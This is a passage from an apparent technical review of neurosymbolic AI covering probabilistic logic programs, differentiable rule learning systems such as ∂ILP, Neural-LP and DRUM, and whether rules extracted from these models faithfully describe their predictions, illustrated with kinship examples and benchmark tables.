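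When the number of distinct lists is manageable, the system calculates the success probability exactly and reuses shared results. Otherwise, it samples proofs and learns from the rewards. Jiao and colleagues compared both versions with earlier systems on sums of two numbers of equal length, with a 24-hour limit. The table includes EXAL, an approximate method that learns from sampled explanations.

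| System | 4 digits | 15 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLay | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| DeepStochLog | 92.7% (141 min) | timed out | timed out |
| EXAL | 91.8% (32 min) | 73.3% (145 min) | timed out |
| DeepProofLog, exact | 94.0% (25 min) | 80.8% (42 min) | 37.8% (106 min) |
| DeepProofLog, sampled | 93.5% (26 min) | 76.9% (50 min) | 0.0% (283 min) |

An accuracy of 37.8% is high for adding two 100-digit numbers. The numbers contain 200 images, and a reader that gets 99.07% of digits right would read all 200 correctly only 15.4% of the time. The exact version succeeds because Jiao and colleagues found an encoding of addition with few distinct lists of conditions. The sampled version is meant for problems without such an encoding, but it got no 100-digit sums right.

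The sampled version was also tested on two knowledge graphs: Family, which records kinship, and WN18RR, which records relations between word meanings. The task was to rank a true fact above 200 randomly altered ones. The score is the average of 1 divided by the true fact's rank, so a perfect model scores 1.

| Method | Family | WN18RR |
|---|---|---|
| RotatE (vectors only) | 0.968 | 0.833 |
| SBR (fuzzy rules) | 0.981 | 0.840 |
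| DeepProofLog | 0.986 | 0.834 |

DeepProofLog needed 12,334 ground evaluations on the Family test set, while a method that grounds rules in advance created 181,095 ground instances at depth 3. This is good evidence that a learned search saves work. The accuracy figures are harder to attribute to the proofs, because DeepProofLog and SBR both start from RotatE's scores and learn a logical adjustment to them. On WN18RR, DeepProofLog's adjustment added only 0.001.

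### Scoring whole worlds

DeepProbLog and DeepProofLog both reason from conditions to conclusions. An undirected model instead treats its rules as weighted soft constraints on complete worlds, as a Markov logic network does. Marra, Diligenti and colleagues (2020), in *Relational Neural Machines*, add neural networks to this design. The probability of a world y is

```
P(y) = (1/Z) · exp( network's score for y
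                    + Σ_c weight_c · true ground instances of rule c )
```

Z is the total over all worlds, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose one paper cites another. A network scores whether each paper is about AI, giving 1 to the citing paper and −0.5 to the cited paper. Under a rule with weight 2, papers cited by AI papers are also about AI.

| Papers about AI | Network | Rule | Total | Probability |
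|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 46% |
| First only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10% |
| Second only | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 17% |
| Neither | 0 | 2 | 2 | 28% |

The rule raises the probability that the second paper is about AI from 38% to 62%. It also lowers the first paper's probability from 73% to 56%, because uncertainty about whether the cited paper is about AI makes the citing paper less likely to be about AI. In ProbLog, adding a rule that derives the second paper's topic would leave the first paper's probability unchanged.

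This two-way influence suits networks of similar items, such as citations. It also makes predictions harder to explain, because they come from comparing worlds rather than from a single proof. A comparison between two worlds can still be explained. The model prefers "both" to "first only" because switching to "first only" would gain 0.5 from the neural network but lose 2 from the rule. In a large citation network, such a comparison might have to include many papers that influence one another.

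The total Z is hard to compute because CiteSeer, the citation dataset used in the experiments, has 3,312 papers and six topics, which gives 6^3312 possible worlds. Training therefore treats the ground instances of a rule as if they were independent, and prediction searches for a high-scoring world with a fuzzy version of the rules. With topic labels for 10% of the papers and all citations visible, accuracy was 70.8%, against 64.0% for the network alone. With 90% of the labels, it was 78.0% against 72.6%. These results date from 2020. EM-NeSy now includes the training method as a special case.

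Two related models change different parts of the formula. Neural Markov logic networks replace the written rules with neural networks that learn to score groups of facts. NeuPSL lets facts have degrees of truth, which turns the search for the best world into a continuous optimisation problem.

### Networks that read derived facts

In DeepProbLog, information passes from the networks to the logic. *DEEPGRAPHLOG for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (Kikaj, Marra and colleagues, 2025) also lets it pass from the logic to the networks. Its graph neural predicates use a GNN that takes the facts of a possible world as a graph and outputs the probability of another fact. Further rules can use that fact, and another GNN can take the facts those rules derive as input.

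One experiment used a family tree with `parentOf` facts and each person's sex. The system had to learn `fatherOf` and `motherOf`, but its training labels only showed who was whose grandfather. Rules linked the grandfather relation to the two unknown ones. DeepGraphLog's F1 scores, which combine missed facts and false alarms, were 98.3 and 98.4 in the paper's results table. A GNN without the rules scored 40.8 and 59.6. (The text of the paper gives somewhat different figures, with the same large gap.)

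The comparison shows that rules can pass a training signal back to relations that have no labels. It is not a strong test against GNNs, because the baseline had no information about how grandfathers relate to fathers. A person could also define `fatherOf` in one line, as a male parent.

A planning experiment tested the layers more directly. One GNN proposed moves for blocks, a rule removed moves onto glass, and a second GNN predicted whether the result was a valid tower. Accuracy was 100%, compared with 75.4% for the same two GNNs without the rule and 66.0% for a single GNN.

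These gains require a lot of computation. The GNN's output can change whenever an edge changes, so the system can no longer compile the query into a circuit and has to run the GNN in every possible world. With 20 uncertain edges, there are more than a million worlds. Kikaj and colleagues expect the number of uncertain edges to stay small in many applications.

### One machine for many logics

With so many designs, it is difficult to tell which choice accounts for a difference in results. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) presents a common language into which models from other systems can be translated. DeepLog then compiles them into circuits that run on graphics processors. A designer can replace probability with fuzzy logic by changing only the model's operations.

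That choice matters because rewriting a rule in a logically equivalent form can change its fuzzy score. In product fuzzy logic, "a and b" is ab, and "a or b" is a + b − ab. In the family example, these formulas give 0.846 for "Homer's record holds, and Bart's or Lisa's does" but 0.896 for "Homer's and Bart's records hold, or Homer's and Lisa's do". The two statements are equivalent, and both have a probability of 0.846.

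DeepLog also lets researchers compare two uses of the same rule. A system can compute `grandparent` from its `parent` predictions, or it can train a separate `grandparent` network and penalise disagreement with the rule. The semantic loss is one such penalty, though *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) notes that it is confined to logic without variables. Only the first use guarantees that predictions follow the rule. It is also the only one in which the rule describes how the model made the prediction. The DeepLog experiments compare both uses, as well as several fuzzy and probabilistic logics, on established benchmarks.

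### What a proof explains

For the two digits, a complete explanation lists both proofs and their contributions of 0.56 and 0.06. A user can recompute the answer and see that 90% of it comes from reading A as 0 and B as 1. If the user knows that A is 0, correcting that reading changes the probability of a sum of 1 from 0.62 to 0.7. The explanation is faithful to the logical step because the program calculated its answer from exactly those two contributions.

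The explanation ends at the neural predicate so, as with the misread birth record, it doesn't show why the network gave 0 a probability of 0.8. In their workshop paper, Marra and colleagues suggest studying the network's internal computation separately. In DeepGraphLog, the unexplained part can come in the middle of the reasoning, where a GNN predicts some facts from others.

Approximation can also make an explanation incomplete. Scallop, a system from 2021, keeps only the most probable proofs. If it kept one proof for `hasgrandchild(abe)`, it would output 0.72 and its explanation would include only Bart. This explanation would be faithful to Scallop's calculation but omit Lisa, whose inclusion raises the program's exact answer to 0.846.

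Jiao and colleagues' claim that DeepProofLog's decisions are fully interpretable because each comes with a proof needs a similar qualification. The proof shows which rules and facts support the answer, but learned vectors determine how probable each step is. On the knowledge graphs, the final ranking also depends on RotatE's scores, which no proof explains.

### The dispute over scale

Critics who doubt that these systems scale have a strong theoretical case, since exact inference is #P-hard and circuits can grow exponentially. Some researchers in the field share the concern. Jiao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that earlier probabilistic systems still could not handle large relational problems. They argued that most attempts to speed up inference had focused on the counting and ignored the cost of finding the proofs.

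The November 2026 workshop paper lists "Probabilistic circuits and NeSy [neurosymbolic AI] cannot scale" among the field's misconceptions. Marra and colleagues accept the hardness results but argue that they don't determine how hard a particular problem is. Many calculations take time proportional to the size of the circuit, and some problems have small circuits. When a problem doesn't have a small circuit, a system can approximate. The paper's largest example is protein design, where an approximate training method handles several thousand interacting amino acids at once.

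Some approximations give guaranteed bounds on the answer. In the family example, when a program has found only the proof through Bart, the answer must be at least 0.72. It can be at most 0.9, because every proof needs Homer's record. The program can stop there or continue until the bounds are close enough. DPNL, a 2026 algorithm, searches for answers without building a complete circuit, and one version stops early with bounds of this kind.

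The results on digit addition support part of this reply. Sums of 100-digit numbers became feasible, even with exact inference, once researchers used the structure of addition. The results also show that a time-out can depend as much on the implementation as on the method. On 100-digit numbers, EXAL exceeded 24 hours in Jiao and colleagues' tests but finished in about six hours in Seibt and colleagues' tests.

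The reply refutes the blanket claim that these methods cannot scale, but it does not show that they scale to large relational databases. Addition has a convenient structure that a company's records may lack. On WN18RR, vectors alone did almost as well as DeepProofLog, and none of the five methods in the July 2026 database benchmark was a probabilistic logic program. The reply also comes from within the field, since the workshop paper's first author, Giuseppe Marra, co-wrote the papers on DeepProofLog, DeepGraphLog, DeepLog, EM-NeSy and Relational Neural Machines.

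## Learning readable rules by gradient descent

In DeepProbLog, a person writes the rules, and training adjusts the networks that supply the facts. ILP finds the rules, but by searching through separate candidates. Gradient descent cannot do that search directly, because it works by small changes and there is nothing halfway between `parent(X, Y)` and `parent(Y, X)`. Several systems from 2017 solved this by giving every option a weight and adjusting the weights during training. If one option ends up with nearly all the weight, a person can read it off as a rule.

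### Weighting candidate rules

In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) present differentiable ILP (∂ILP), which generates every rule that fits a template and assigns a weight to each whole rule. Softmax converts the weights into probabilities, and the model's prediction is the average of the candidate rules' predictions, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose `grandparent(X, Y)` has three candidate bodies. The positive examples are (Abe, Bart) and (Abe, Lisa), and the negative examples are (Abe, Homer) and (Homer, Bart).

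| Candidate body | Derives the positives | Derives the negatives | Probability at start | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y)` | yes | no | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| `parent(X, Y)` | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| `parent(Y, X)` | no | no | 0.33 | 0.23 |

At the start, every pair scores 0.33. The last column shows the effect of one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5. The third candidate makes no false predictions about these pairs, but its probability still falls because it takes up weight that could go to the correct rule.

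The full system has some further parts. When facts are uncertain, it multiplies the values of a rule's two conditions and takes the maximum over U. It repeats the inference for a fixed number of steps, so a rule can use its own conclusions, as the `ancestor` rule does. It can also invent predicates. The grandparent dataset from the introduction records fathers and mothers but not parents, and on that family ∂ILP found this program:

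```
grandparent(X, Y) if pred1(X, U) and pred1(U, Y)
pred1(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
pred1(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)
```

The invented predicate `pred1` means "parent", although nobody supplied that concept. The learned program generalised correctly to new data in 96.5% of 200 runs from random starting weights. ∂ILP also learned rules for divisibility by 3 from only the numbers 0 to 6, and the rules hold for numbers of any size.

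That second task succeeded in only 10% of runs. The others got stuck in local optima, where every small change to the weights makes the fit worse even though a much better program exists. Evans and Grefenstette recommend running the system about 100 times and keeping the program with the lowest training loss. This takes about 100 times as much computation, but at a 10% success rate, the chance that all 100 runs fail is about 1 in 40,000.

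The number of candidates is a harder problem. With one background predicate, a rule for a two-place target has 8 possible bodies if it uses no extra variable, and 58 if it uses one extra variable and may refer to the target itself. ∂ILP defines each predicate by two rules and puts a weight on every pair, which makes 8 × 58 = 464 weights. A version with a separate weight for each rule needed less memory but could not escape local optima on the harder tasks. The intermediate products alone take up about

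```
3 × (ground facts) × (people) × (pairs of rules)
```

numbers. For four people this is 183,744, and for a thousand it is about 2.8 trillion. Evans and Grefenstette therefore tested only small problems, and they called the need for templates the key weakness of ILP systems, including their own.

Rounding can also change the model's predictions. To print a program, ∂ILP keeps every rule with a probability above 0.1, a threshold its developers describe as arbitrary. On clean data this rarely matters, because a successful run puts nearly all the probability on one program. But if training had stopped after the single step in the table, the printed program would contain all three rules. It would derive that Abe is Homer's grandparent, which the model scored at only 0.14.

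### Matching symbols by similarity

The neural theorem prover in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (Rocktäschel and Riedel, 2017) represents every predicate and every person as a vector. An ordinary prover can apply a rule about `grandfather` only to a query about `grandfather`, but a neural theorem prover can also apply it to a query about `grandpa`, with a score of e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two predicates' vectors. A proof gets the score of its weakest match, and a query gets the score of its best proof.

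To learn a rule, the prover starts from a template with three unknown predicates:

```
r(X, Y) if s(X, U) and t(U, Y)
```

Training moves the vectors of r, s and t until known facts have good proofs and randomly altered facts do not. The system then prints the known predicate nearest to each vector. If r is at distance 0.1 from `grandparent`, s at 0.1 from `parent` and t at 0.5 from `parent`, the system prints the grandparent rule with a confidence of e^(−0.5) = 0.61.

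But t may also lie close to other predicates. If its distance from `sibling` is 0.6, this match scores 0.55. Abe is a parent of Homer, and Homer is a sibling of Herb, so the same rule derives that Abe is the grandparent of his own son Herb, with a score of 0.55. The conclusion that Abe is Bart's grandparent scores only slightly higher, at 0.61. The printed rule doesn't show that t also matches `sibling`, and its confidence is only an upper bound on the score of a proof that uses it.

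Soft matching also takes a lot of computation. An ordinary prover abandons a proof at the first mismatch, but here almost any two symbols match to some degree, so the network has to represent every possible proof up to a fixed depth. Learning is slow because the vectors start out random and only the best proof receives a gradient. On a dataset of kinship terms, joint training with ComplEx, a model that scores facts from vectors alone, raised the prover's mean reciprocal rank (MRR, the ranking score given for DeepProofLog in the previous section) from 0.60 to 0.80. ComplEx alone scored 0.81. *Learning Reasoning Strategies in End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2020) introduces a successor that generates a few rules for each query instead of trying a fixed set every time.

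### Chains of relation matrices

Neural-LP puts its weights on the individual steps of a rule. In *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) represent each predicate as a matrix, with a 1 in row i and column j if the predicate holds between person i and person j. With the people in the order Abe, Homer, Bart, Lisa, the vector for Bart is (0, 0, 1, 0), and two multiplications apply the grandparent rule:

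```
M_parent · (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 0, 0)      Homer
M_parent · (0, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 0)      Abe
```

To learn the rule, the model multiplies by a weighted mixture of all the matrices at each step. Suppose `parent` has weight 0.9 and `sibling` 0.1 at both steps. The path through two parents then has confidence 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is Abe's score as Bart's grandparent. Homer gets 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, because he is a parent of Bart's sibling Lisa. A recurrent network sets the weights, and a second set of weights lets the model choose between shorter and longer chains.

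This avoids listing whole rules, since two steps with 100 predicates need 200 weights instead of 10,000. But the confidences of the rules can no longer vary independently. Someone's sibling-in-law is either the spouse of a sibling or the sibling of a spouse. A two-step model that gives `spouse` and `sibling` weights of 0.5 each at both steps gives both rules a confidence of 0.25. But it also gives that confidence to the sibling of a sibling and the spouse of a spouse. DRUM, a 2019 successor, adds up several chains, each with its own weights, so one can learn "spouse, then sibling" and another "sibling, then spouse".

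Because the rules do not mention particular people or things, they transfer well to new ones. When Yang and colleagues tested Neural-LP only on entities absent from the training examples, it still ranked the right answer in the top ten 94.5% of the time on WN18, a dataset of relations between words. TransE, which learns a vector for each entity, did so 0.01% of the time. WN18 is easy for rules because many of its relations also appear in reverse. On a harder set of general facts, Neural-LP scored 28.0% and TransE 0.5%.

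Neural-LP keeps its soft weights when it makes predictions, and Yang and colleagues treat them as confidences in the rules. Prediction therefore needs no rounding, but explanation still does, because a person can read only a few of the many weighted chains. Those few may not match the model's predictions. The cut-off for accepting a rule also varies. In its benchmark of rule learners, *RuDaS* (2019) set the cut-off by trial and error at 0.6 for Neural-LP and at 0 for neural theorem provers, which means accepting every rule.

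*Differentiable Horn Programs* (September 2026) suggests that better cut-offs may not be enough. It constructs a network that can exactly represent any program of simple if-then rules without variables, and gives a formula for the weights. When the network was trained on artificial programs by gradient descent, the weights it learned were far from those given by the formula. The rules appeared to be spread over many weights, so reading them off one weight at a time would fail. The theory does not cover rules with variables, such as the grandparent rule.

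### Relational concept bottlenecks

The systems above mostly start from recorded facts. A concept bottleneck model starts from raw data such as an image, predicts named concepts like "red" and "round", and predicts "tomato" from those. It handles one thing at a time, so it has no place for a concept like `parent(homer, bart)`, which concerns two. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the design to relations. Their model has four parts:

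- The atom encoder is a network for each predicate. It takes the features of the people involved, such as two photographs, and outputs a vector and a score for a fact like `parent(abe, homer)`.
- The template lists the facts that may influence a prediction. For `grandparent(X, Y)` it lists `parent(X, U)` and `parent(U, Y)`.
- The predictor combines the listed facts into one score for each choice of U.
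- The aggregation step combines those scores into the final prediction.

With this template, the predictor has to learn whether both facts must hold, one is enough, or one must be false. In a lifted relational neural network, the template itself fixes how the facts combine.

Suppose it has learned that both must hold, and computes "and" as the smaller of the two scores. For Abe and Bart, the model tries all four people as U:

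| U | `parent(abe, U)` | `parent(U, bart)` | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Homer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bart | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lisa | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The aggregation step takes the maximum, 0.90. A maximum exceeds a threshold exactly when at least one of its inputs does:

```
max over U of score(U) > 0.5    if and only if    there is a U with score(U) > 0.5
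```

The model can therefore truthfully explain its prediction with "there is someone whose parent is Abe and who is a parent of Bart", and it can name Homer. A sum would not justify this explanation, because ten people with scores of 0.1 would count as much as one person with a score of 1. An average would make Homer matter less in a larger family.

The maximum guarantees only that the predictor gives some U a high score, so the explanation also depends on what the predictor computes, and it may not use both facts listed in the template. An ordinary neural network, for example, could learn to output its second input and ignore its first. The table would give almost the same result, with 0.90 for Homer. But the true explanation would be "Bart has a parent", and Abe would also count as the grandparent of Homer's neighbours' children.

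The readable version, R-DCR, therefore uses a rule as its predictor. A neural module uses the vectors of the listed facts to determine whether each fact must be true, must be false or is irrelevant. The model then applies the resulting rule to the scores. This makes the last step fully readable, but a neural network still chooses the rule, which can differ from one prediction to the next. In principle, the module could choose "Homer is Bart's parent" when its calculations favour a yes and "Homer is not Bart's parent" when they favour a no. Each rule would then correctly describe the final calculation, even though the neural module had already determined the answer. A user can check for this by comparing the rules the model applies to many pairs.

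### Hanoi, rock-paper-scissors and knowledge graphs

Barbiero and colleagues built two small image datasets to test the design. In rock-paper-scissors, the model predicts from images of two hands whether a player wins, loses or ties. In Tower of Hanoi, it predicts from images of disks in a stack whether each disk is well placed, meaning it has a larger disk below it and a smaller one above. Scores are ROC-AUC (called AUROC in earlier sections), where chance is 50.

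| Model | Rock-paper-scissors | Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck, linear predictor | 54.74 | 51.02 |
| Ordinary bottleneck, deep predictor | 53.01 | 54.94 |
| Flat model that receives every fact | 50.74 | 82.91 |
| Relational bottleneck, linear predictor | 51.04 | 100.00 |
| Relational bottleneck, deep predictor | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Relational bottleneck, learned rules (R-DCR) | 98.77 | 99.99 |

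The ordinary models had little chance of doing well, because one hand doesn't determine who won. Their scores confirm that the tasks are relational. Among the relational models, the linear predictor cannot express the combinations of hands that decide rock-paper-scissors. The rule learner can, and it comes close to the opaque deep predictor on both tasks.

Most of the printed rules are sensible. For example, one rule for rock-paper-scissors is that a player with paper wins if the other has rock. But one of the two rules printed for Hanoi requires disk A to be larger than disk B and disk B to be larger than disk A, which is impossible in a real tower. Either the rule never applies, or the network's `larger` does not mean "larger". The score of 99.99 does not reveal either problem.

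On Countries S1, where the task is to infer which region a country belongs to, R-DCR reached an MRR of 98.33 out of 100, compared with 91.56 for an opaque model based on vectors. It found the rule that a country lies in a region if it lies in some part of that region. The template made this much easier because it listed only four facts, including the rule's two conditions.

WN18RR, a harder version of WN18, gives the cleanest estimate of how much readability reduces accuracy. R-DCR scored an MRR of 0.47, and the same model with an opaque predictor scored 0.49. On a second large graph, FB15k-237, both scored 0.35. (DeepProofLog's much higher score on WN18RR came from an easier test.) The loss is small, but both versions start from vectors trained to score facts, so these results don't show how much the rules contribute.

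For the intervention test, the researchers added noise to the images until the models got about half the concepts wrong, then corrected the concepts. The ordinary deep bottleneck went from 50.8 to 47.8 on rock-paper-scissors and from 50.4 to 60.1 on Hanoi. R-DCR rose from about 50 to 100 on both. For R-DCR, the researchers corrected the rules as well as the concepts, and correct rules applied to correct facts always give correct answers. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the model had learned, but it confirms that the model follows corrections, which a user needs to repair it.

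The last test used models trained on three disks and gave them taller towers. The relational models' score fell gradually from about 100 to about 85 as the number of disks rose to seven, while the flat model failed with four. A correct rule about neighbouring disks holds at any height, so a model with perfect concepts and rules would not have declined at all. The decline may come from taking the maximum over every choice of a rule's extra variables. A rule with two extra variables has 9 choices with three disks and 49 with seven, and a single misread pair can be enough to produce a false "yes".

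### The price of templates

As in ILP, a narrow template can exclude the correct rule, but a wide one adds variables, which increases the computation needed for grounding. The flat model, the extreme case, timed out on all the citation and country datasets.

Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that later versions could generate templates automatically. On WN18RR they made the problem manageable by using only ground instances whose conditions were all recorded in the training data. The run still took over 14 hours, while the other experiments finished within one. This restriction also changes the meaning of an explanation from "there is a U" to "there is a U with recorded links", so the rule doesn't support a grandparent link that depends on a missing parent fact.

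### Rule learners from 2025 and 2026

Recent systems try to remove some of these restrictions. *ANDRE* (2026) learns rules with variables and needs no templates. It learns a soft choice between including, negating and leaving out each predicate that could appear in a rule's body. Extra loss terms push each choice towards a single option and make sure that the variables connect, so that the result is a valid rule. This deals with rounding during training, when the model can still adapt to it.

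An ordinary concept bottleneck predicts concepts without explaining them. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that learns rules for deriving some concepts from others, such as "danger ahead" from "pedestrian present". It also learns an order for the concepts so that none explains itself. If a user corrects "pedestrian present", the model updates everything that depends on it. The rules have no variables, so they cannot express `grandparent`, and a network still predicts the first concepts directly from the image.

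The model stores all its rules in a memory that people can inspect in advance, and a neural selector chooses among them for each prediction. Debot and colleagues prove that with at least two rules per concept, the model can represent any yes-or-no classification, whatever the concepts are. They present this as a strength, and it is one for accuracy. But if the concepts lack the information needed for an answer, the opaque selector must be supplying it. The theorem therefore also implies that the printed rule may leave out the deciding factor.

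Learning from images without labels is harder still. ∂ILP could learn rules about handwritten digits, but its main image experiments relied on a network already trained to recognise them. Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, present γILP, which does without such labels. In a family album, for instance, it would know that one photograph is a parent of another but not who is in either. It works as follows:

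1. A pretrained network turns each image into a vector, and a clustering step groups similar images.
2. For a positive example, the system puts the two images in place of X and Y and chooses a third image linked to them as U. For a negative example, it replaces X with a random image.
3. It records which possible conditions hold. With the predicates `parent` and `grandparent` and three variables there are 11, after leaving out the target itself.
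4. A network learns how much weight each condition has in each rule, and the system prints the conditions above a threshold.

This resembles the propositionalisation behind deep relational machines, except that the whole process can be trained together. *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026), by some of the same researchers, describes an earlier system that learned rules from raw time series but did not handle relations between images. γILP needs no written templates, though with three variables it favours rules in which U links X to Y, as in the grandparent rule. Gao and colleagues found that it performed well on standard relational datasets and on images.

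When the data contain no named relations, γILP prints rules with placeholder predicates. The system infers each placeholder's meaning from the images that fill its variables, and a language model puts that meaning into words. The resulting name makes the rule readable, but the name's accuracy needs to be checked separately. In a side experiment in 2017, Evans and Grefenstette let ∂ILP learn for itself which digit each image showed while it learned the relation "is one less than". It assigned each image of a digit n to the number 9 − n, then used the background predicate for "is one more than" in its rule. Its answers could all be right even though the relation named in the rule was the opposite of the one it computed.

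## Checking whether extracted rules match the network

Neural-LP makes predictions by weighting chains of relations, and a separate procedure outputs the high-confidence chains as rules. Early evaluations checked whether those rules looked right. *DRUM* (2019) introduced a successor to Neural-LP and compared the two by having human annotators go down each system's ranked list and mark the first rule that seemed wrong. Neural-LP did worse, partly because it gave high confidence to the rule "son(B, A) if brother(B, A)". This comparison tests only whether the rules are plausible, since a false rule may still describe exactly what the model does.

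### Rules that don't match Neural-LP's predictions

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik (2022), in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning*, compared the printed rules with the model itself. Their counterexample translates easily to families. Suppose Neural-LP has learned this rule with a confidence of 0.5, and predicts a fact when its score exceeds 0.75:

```
sibling(X, Y) if child(X, U) and parent(U, Y)
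```

The model adds up the confidence over every value of U. If Homer is the only recorded parent of Bart and Lisa, `sibling(bart, lisa)` scores 0.5 and the model doesn't predict it. Adding their mother, Marge, to the data raises the score to 1.0, and the model predicts it.

If the system prints every rule with a confidence above 0.4, the list includes this rule, which is unsound because it derives `sibling(bart, lisa)` from Homer's records alone. If the system prints only rules above 0.75, the list is empty and doesn't account for the prediction the model makes from both parents' records. Rules printed at or above the prediction threshold are always sound, but they can miss predictions that depend on several matches.

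No other set of Datalog rules would fit this model either, because Datalog can check whether a linking parent exists but can't count linking parents. Suppose some rules derive `sibling(bart, lisa)` from both parents' records without mentioning Marge by name. If "Marge" is replaced with "Homer" in every record, every condition that held before still holds, because two variables in a rule may stand for the same person. The rules therefore still derive the fact, but the model predicts nothing from Homer's records alone.

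When Tena Cucala and colleagues extracted only sound rules, the rules often derived less than 3% of the model's predictions on two families of benchmarks, and typically 5% to 30% on a third. A model with chains of up to three steps computes a rule's confidence by multiplying seven numbers, most of them below 0.5, so few rules reach a confidence of 0.01 on their own.

Replacing every sum in the model with a maximum fixes this. A second parent then adds nothing to a fact's score, which is the highest confidence of any single rule that derives the fact. If the system prints every rule whose confidence is above the prediction threshold, the rules and the model agree on every dataset.

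The repaired model was more accurate than the original on nine of twelve benchmarks. On two of the other three, accuracy fell from 48.4% to 26.8% and from 46.0% to 17.0%. These drops are less serious than they look, because the original model had found fewer than 1% of the true facts. Half the test facts were false, so the original scored nearly 50% by predicting almost nothing. The repaired model scored lower because it made many false predictions.

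### Counting in DRUM

DRUM also counts matches. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) found in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* that DRUM's extracted rules derived less than 7% of its predictions. To show the danger of unsound rules, they give the example of a rule that a patient has any disease indicated by one of their symptoms. A doctor who read this rule would expect the model to diagnose tuberculosis in everyone with a fever, even if the model does not.

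Their solution is to extend Datalog with inequalities, which allow a rule to count:

```
sibling(X, Y) if child(X, U) and parent(U, Y)
    and child(X, V) and parent(V, Y) and U ≠ V
```

This rule matches the sibling model exactly. Wang and colleagues prove that every DRUM model has an equivalent set of rules of this kind, and give an algorithm that finds it. But the algorithm must consider every combination of chains and counts, which is usually far too many. A faster version takes one dataset and finds sound rules that derive all the model's predictions on it. This took less than three minutes on their benchmarks.

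They also tried two simpler versions of the model. MMDRUM uses maximums throughout, so ordinary chain rules describe it completely. SMDRUM still adds the outputs of its three sub-models, which lets it combine chains. For example, it can require that someone was born in a country and also lives there.

| Accuracy (%) | DRUM | SMDRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 90.2 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| NELL-995 v2 | 66.9 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
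| FB15k-237 v4 | 65.3 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| WN18RR v2 | 80.4 | 71.3 | 58.5 |

How much performance a model loses when its rules are made faithful depends on whether counting helps with the task. Counting evidently doesn't help on kinship, where the simplest DRUM model did best. On WN18RR v2, the same simplification lowered the score by 22 points.

### Why a highlighted subgraph is weaker

Graph neural networks don't come with a list of rules to check. A common way to explain one of their predictions is to highlight the nodes and edges that mattered most to it. Consider a one-layer network that predicts `haschild` for anyone who scores at least 1:

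```
score(X) = number of X's children − number of X's classmates
```

A network could plausibly learn this, because people with recorded classmates are mostly children. Abe has one child and no classmates, so he scores 1. An explainer would highlight the edge from Abe to Homer, which is the source of his score. But the prediction also depended on the absence of classmates, and a subgraph made of existing edges can't show an absence. If Abe joins an evening class with Nora, the highlighted edge remains but the network no longer makes the prediction.

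A sound rule has no counterexamples. The rule "haschild(X) if parent(X, U) and person(U)" is unsound for this network because the evening class is a counterexample.

Some methods, such as LogicXGNN, build general rules from many local explanations, in its case collections of subgraphs. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, argue that such subgraphs may contain details peculiar to single nodes, which makes the rules less general. They work with simple graph convolution networks, which have no activation functions between layers. For each node, they find a minimal set of node features sufficient to preserve the predicted class. They then train decision trees on these sets and read rules from the trees. The rules are compact and have high fidelity to the network.

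High fidelity doesn't prove that the rules are sound. Morris and Horrocks make this point about earlier logical explainers for GNNs, including one that also used decision trees.

### Why non-negative weights make a network monotonic

The prediction about Abe disappeared because classmates have a negative weight. This can't happen in a network without negative weights. In the GNN layer from the introduction, every node starts with zeros and ones that record its properties. A new fact can only change a zero to a one or add a neighbour to a sum. If the matrices A and B_c contain no negative numbers, neither change can lower the total. The constant b can be negative because it doesn't depend on the facts. An activation function such as ReLU never turns a larger input into a smaller output, and its outputs are never negative, so the same argument applies to the next layer. Adding facts therefore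 never lowers the final scores, so the network is monotonic.

Adding facts never removes a conclusion drawn from rules without negation, so a network equivalent to a set of such rules must be monotonic. For a single rule to be sound, the score for its head only has to stay above the threshold whenever its body holds.

Developers can make a network monotonic by setting all negative weights to zero after every training step.

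### Testing a candidate rule

For a monotonic network, there is a simple test of whether a rule is sound. Morris and colleagues take it from *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023):

1. Invent as many people as the rule has variables.
2. Replace the variables with these people in every possible way, including ways that use the same person twice.
3. For each way, build a dataset that contains only the facts in the rule's body, and run the network on it.
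4. The rule is sound if the network predicts the head every time. Otherwise, the dataset where it fails is a counterexample.

This covers every possible dataset because, wherever the rule's body holds, the data contain a copy of one of these small datasets, and the remaining facts can't lower the score.

Here is the rule for the two-layer network in the introduction, which counts grandchildren:

```
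hasgrandchild(X) if parent(X, U) and parent(U, Y) and person(Y)
```

Three variables can be replaced with three people in 27 ways. The network doesn't use people's names, so only five of these cases differ: all three variables stand for different people, exactly two stand for the same person (three cases, one for each pair), or all three stand for the same person. The test includes impossible families, such as one where a person is their own parent. X scores 1 in all five cases, so the rule is sound if the threshold is 1.

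If the threshold is 2, the rule fails. A designer might then add a second grandchild, with the conditions `parent(U, Z)` and `person(Z)`. The rule still fails because Y and Z can be the same person, which gives X a score of only 1. Adding the inequality Y ≠ Z makes the rule sound.

### Safe channels

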